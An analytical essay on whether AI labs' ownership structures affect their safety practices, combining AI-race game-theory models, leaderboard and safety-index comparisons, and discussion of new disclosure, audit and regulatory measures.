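*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

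In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what they call enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Doing so is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s. The runner-up therefore stays back as long as

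s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's safety level can be at most Δ/e, capped at 1. If the leader were any more cautious, the runner-up would lower its own safety level to overtake it.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Safety if e = 0.25 | Safety if e = 0.5 | Safety if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ownership affects e, the lab's stake in beating its rivals. The stake is higher if investors lose money when a rival wins, or if the lab's mission rests on distrust of competitors. Market position affects Δ, the lab's lead. Doubling the lead has exactly the same effect on safety as halving the stake, so an outsider who observes only the chosen level of safety can't tell whether a large lead or a low stake produced it. For example, a leader with a safety level of 0.4 might have a lead of 0.1 and owners who care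 little about winning, or a lead of 0.4 and owners who care a great deal.

Comparing labs by owner is further complicated because one lab's ownership could affect another lab's testing. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the runner-up's. A leading lab with well-meaning trustees would therefore have to cut its safety if the lab behind it hated losing. A comparison of the two labs would then miss the effect of ownership or even get its direction wrong.

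When each team knows only its own capability, its position still affects how much safety it chooses. With n teams, a team of capability x chooses safety x / (e × (n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1. For five teams with e = 1, that is x/5, so more capable teams choose more safety even though all five have the same stake in winning.

Real labs know roughly where they stand because public leaderboards rank their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's AI institute, lists scores from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points. xAI and Google were less than ten points behind, OpenAI was 22 behind, Alibaba 54 and DeepSeek 79. By the formula used for chess ratings, a lead of D points means winning a share

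1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of comparisons. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI comes to about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. With leads that small, the model predicts little safety from whoever happens to be first, unless the runner-up hardly minds losing.

The Arena scores also allow a fairer permutation test. Alibaba Cloud and Mistral were never likely to match Anthropic's safety program, so outscoring them is weak evidence about ownership. Country also matters, because both mission-bound labs are American and the Institute warns that Chinese labs publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government regulates them in other ways. The evidence weakens quickly when the comparison is restricted to more similar labs.

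| Labs compared | Possible arrangements | Chance that the two mission-bound labs score highest |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 36 | 2.8% |
| The five American labs | 10 | 10% |
| The four closest on Arena (Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI) | 6 | 17% |
| The three with figures for releases, testing and compute | 3 | 33% |

xAI was level with Google on Arena in March but scores 0.65 on the index against Google's 2.01, so being behind on capability can't explain xAI's low score. But Arena covers only publicly available models, and by April Anthropic had a much stronger one that it was withholding.

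An experiment with human players suggests that position can drive risk-taking even among players with no shareholders or charter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early momentum, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind led people to choose Unsafe, and that their general attitude to risk was not enough to explain those choices. This evidence about position is only suggestive, because the participants were playing a game and the researchers varied only the maximum risk, not how far behind anyone started.

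### When the leader can afford to slow down

In the 2013 model, each team decides once. Real labs can watch each other and adjust, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this. At every moment, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

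The outcome depends on the risk λ, a single number that summarizes how dangerous racing is.

| Risk | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Race; lasting joint restraint from a tie fails |
| λ between the two limits | Either race or keep pace with safety research |
| λ above (1 − g) × α | Keep pace with safety research; permanent racing fails |

In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which λ is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader expects its rival to hold back after catching up, the leader slows down. If it expects the rival to race regardless, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. The firm, its owners and the danger are the same in both cases, and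 only the leader's beliefs about its rival differ.

Suppose the risk stays at 0.9 whenever the firms are ahead of safety research, but owners at both firms care less about profit, so that the stake, α, falls from 2 to 1.5. The limits drop to 0.25 and 0.75, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms ignore all harm from a disaster except their own lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted other people's losses. A mission-bound owner is supposed to count those losses. In theory, then, ownership can matter a good deal, but mostly when the risk is near one of the limits and both firms' owners have the same priorities.

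A firm's lead also affects whether it races. In the cooperative equilibrium, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research slows or stops while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. If safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing. Someone who compared the two firms while the follower was catching up might attribute the difference in their behavior to their owners, even though the owners are the same in the model.

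The two models give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found the danger lowest when no team knew anyone's capability, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh found that a longer delay between building a model internally and deploying it makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. The second result seems closer to the labs' situation, since labs can respond to what they learn.

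A strong position also attracts government attention. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could assess the model. The preview began on June 26, and the public release was on July 9. Dating GPT-5.6 from the preview would shorten one of OpenAI's gaps between releases in 2026 from 77 days to 64 and lengthen the next from 56 to 69. Its median gap for the year would rise from 56 days to 60. The change is small, but officials intervene only with the most capable models, and in mid-2026 those came from the two mission-bound labs.

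### Founders choose the legal form

Founders who worry about safety are more likely to choose a legal form that protects it, and they would probably have run a more careful lab under any form. Comparisons of hospitals have the same kind of selection problem, but at AI labs the founders who choose the form then stay to run the lab.

Suppose cautious founders test each model for four weeks longer than other founders do, and a mission-bound form adds one week whoever is in charge. If 80% of mission-bound labs have cautious founders, compared with 20% of ordinary labs, the average gap in testing will be

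1 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 4 = 3.4 weeks.

Someone who credited the whole gap to ownership would overstate its effect more than threefold.

Anthropic's caution over Mythos could come from the Trust or from the people who wanted a Trust. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI, which a nonprofit already controlled, and helped give Anthropic a different structure, so they evidently didn't think OpenAI's structure was enough.

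Sam Altman has run OpenAI both with and without a cap on profits. OpenAI's leaders proposed the 2024 restructuring and said they needed it to attract investment. Here too, the ownership form depends on what the leaders want, though the attorneys general limited how far they could change it.

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and has since run xAI as an ordinary company, a benefit corporation and a part of SpaceX. The changes in xAI's ownership form had no visible effect on how it behaved, which is what we would expect if leadership matters more than form.

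Properly separating the effects of ownership and a founder's caution would require a lab with a cautious founder and an ordinary owner. Google DeepMind comes closest. Its co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause, and the lab has the highest index score of any ordinary company. That fits the idea that founders influence a lab's behavior, but it is a single case, and Google's resources could explain the score equally well.

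A gap between a founder's public statements and the company's conduct on policy is not good evidence of an owner's influence. The index reviewers saw such a gap between Hassabis's statements and Google's conduct, but they saw a similar one at xAI, where Musk is both founder and controlling owner. Musk personally supported SB 1047, a proposed California safety law, while xAI was mostly silent on policy.

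Changes over time are a little more useful. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Its owners and legal form hadn't changed, but its AI leadership had, and reviewers noticed a new attitude to risk after the reshuffle. This favors leadership as an explanation. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the period when it joined SpaceX, with Musk in charge throughout. This was also the first time xAI didn't answer the survey, so its fall is probably too hard to separate from the change in disclosure to favor any explanation.

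### Labs with similar resources

Funding is harder to separate from ownership, because a lab's ownership form may partly explain how much money it has. As a rough check, each mission-bound lab can be paired with an ordinary lab that had similar computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates pair OpenAI with Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Meta. OpenAI scores 0.27 higher than Google DeepMind on the index, and Anthropic scores 1.34 higher than Meta. Funding therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic's score is twice Meta's, but nearly all of the gap between OpenAI and the average ordinary lab disappears when OpenAI is compared with an ordinary lab that has similar resources.

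### Which comparisons hold up

The most reliable comparison is between OpenAI and its own past. Its testing time fell from months to days while the same nonprofit controlled it and, apart from five days in 2023, the same chief executive led it, so neither a change of ownership form nor a permanent change of leader can explain the fall.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the most closely matched pair of labs with different owners. They have similar computing power, similar Arena scores and products for the general public. Both report giving outside evaluators two to three weeks at most. Google DeepMind has published more safety research, while OpenAI scores slightly higher on the index and has announced two pauses. Whatever effect ownership has, it hasn't produced a large difference between these two labs. However, the labs have different leaders, and OpenAI's pauses followed failures that Google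 DeepMind may not have had.

The mission-bound labs also differ from each other. Anthropic scores 0.38 higher than OpenAI, a larger gap than the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The two mission-bound labs average 2.47 and the seven ordinary labs average 0.93, a gap of 1.54. The gap shrinks to 0.46 when the mission-bound labs are compared with Google DeepMind alone. Most of the apparent effect of ownership comes from including labs that are smaller, less capable, less open or in other countries.

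The available data can't support several other comparisons. The estimated effect of OpenAI's recapitalization on its release speed changed sign when more months of data came in. No lab publishes the share of its staff who work on safety, so nobody can compare labs on safety staffing. There are so few figures for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral that they can't really serve as a comparison group for anything except disclosure.

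### What new disclosures could add

SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares in 2026, so all five American labs except OpenAI now belong to companies that publish quarterly accounts. These accounts could help measure the capital share, which is the share of a lab's research spending that goes to computing rather than to people, and one of the measures that Chan and colleagues recommend. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure made up 74% of combined spending on compute, infrastructure and personnel. But that figure includes the cost of serving customers, and the accounts don't list safety research separately. The accounts of Google, Meta and SpaceX also combine the lab's figures with those of much larger businesses.

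California's SB 53 helps in a different way, because it applies to large developers regardless of who owns them. Its transparency reports should reduce the advantage labs now get from saying nothing. The law also protects certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and it requires an anonymous internal reporting channel that gives monthly updates to those who use it. Leaks might then depend less on a lab's culture, although researchers won't learn of concerns that stay inside the company.

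The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, so a researcher can subtract the actual days from 20 and compare labs by their shortfalls. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6, a shortfall of 17. But signing the code is voluntary, so labs that expect to do badly can decline to sign.

Outside auditors could add the most. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by December 31. All of these companies except Nvidia, a chipmaker, own one of the five American labs in ARK's table. An Illinois law, SB 315, separately requires independent audits. Such checks have been rare until now, and the index reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its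 safety tests.

An auditor can see a lab's planned testing schedule, which outsiders cannot. Suppose a lab schedules 30 days of testing in March, a rival announces a launch in April, and the lab releases after 20 days. If the auditor had logged the original schedule and the reason for each change, the ten days cut from testing would be close to a direct measurement of racing. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could require such a log. The confidential reporting to governments that Chan and colleagues propose might make only industry-wide totals public, which would protect trade secrets but make it impossible to compare labs with different owners.

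Better records would not increase the number of labs available to compare. With two mission-bound labs among five, there are ten possible ways to assign the mission-bound label, whether auditors cover one quarter or forty. Extra quarters are most useful when a lab changes its owner or leader, because each change allows a new before-and-after comparison. OpenAI may list its shares in 2027, so auditors would need to start recording its testing plans before then.
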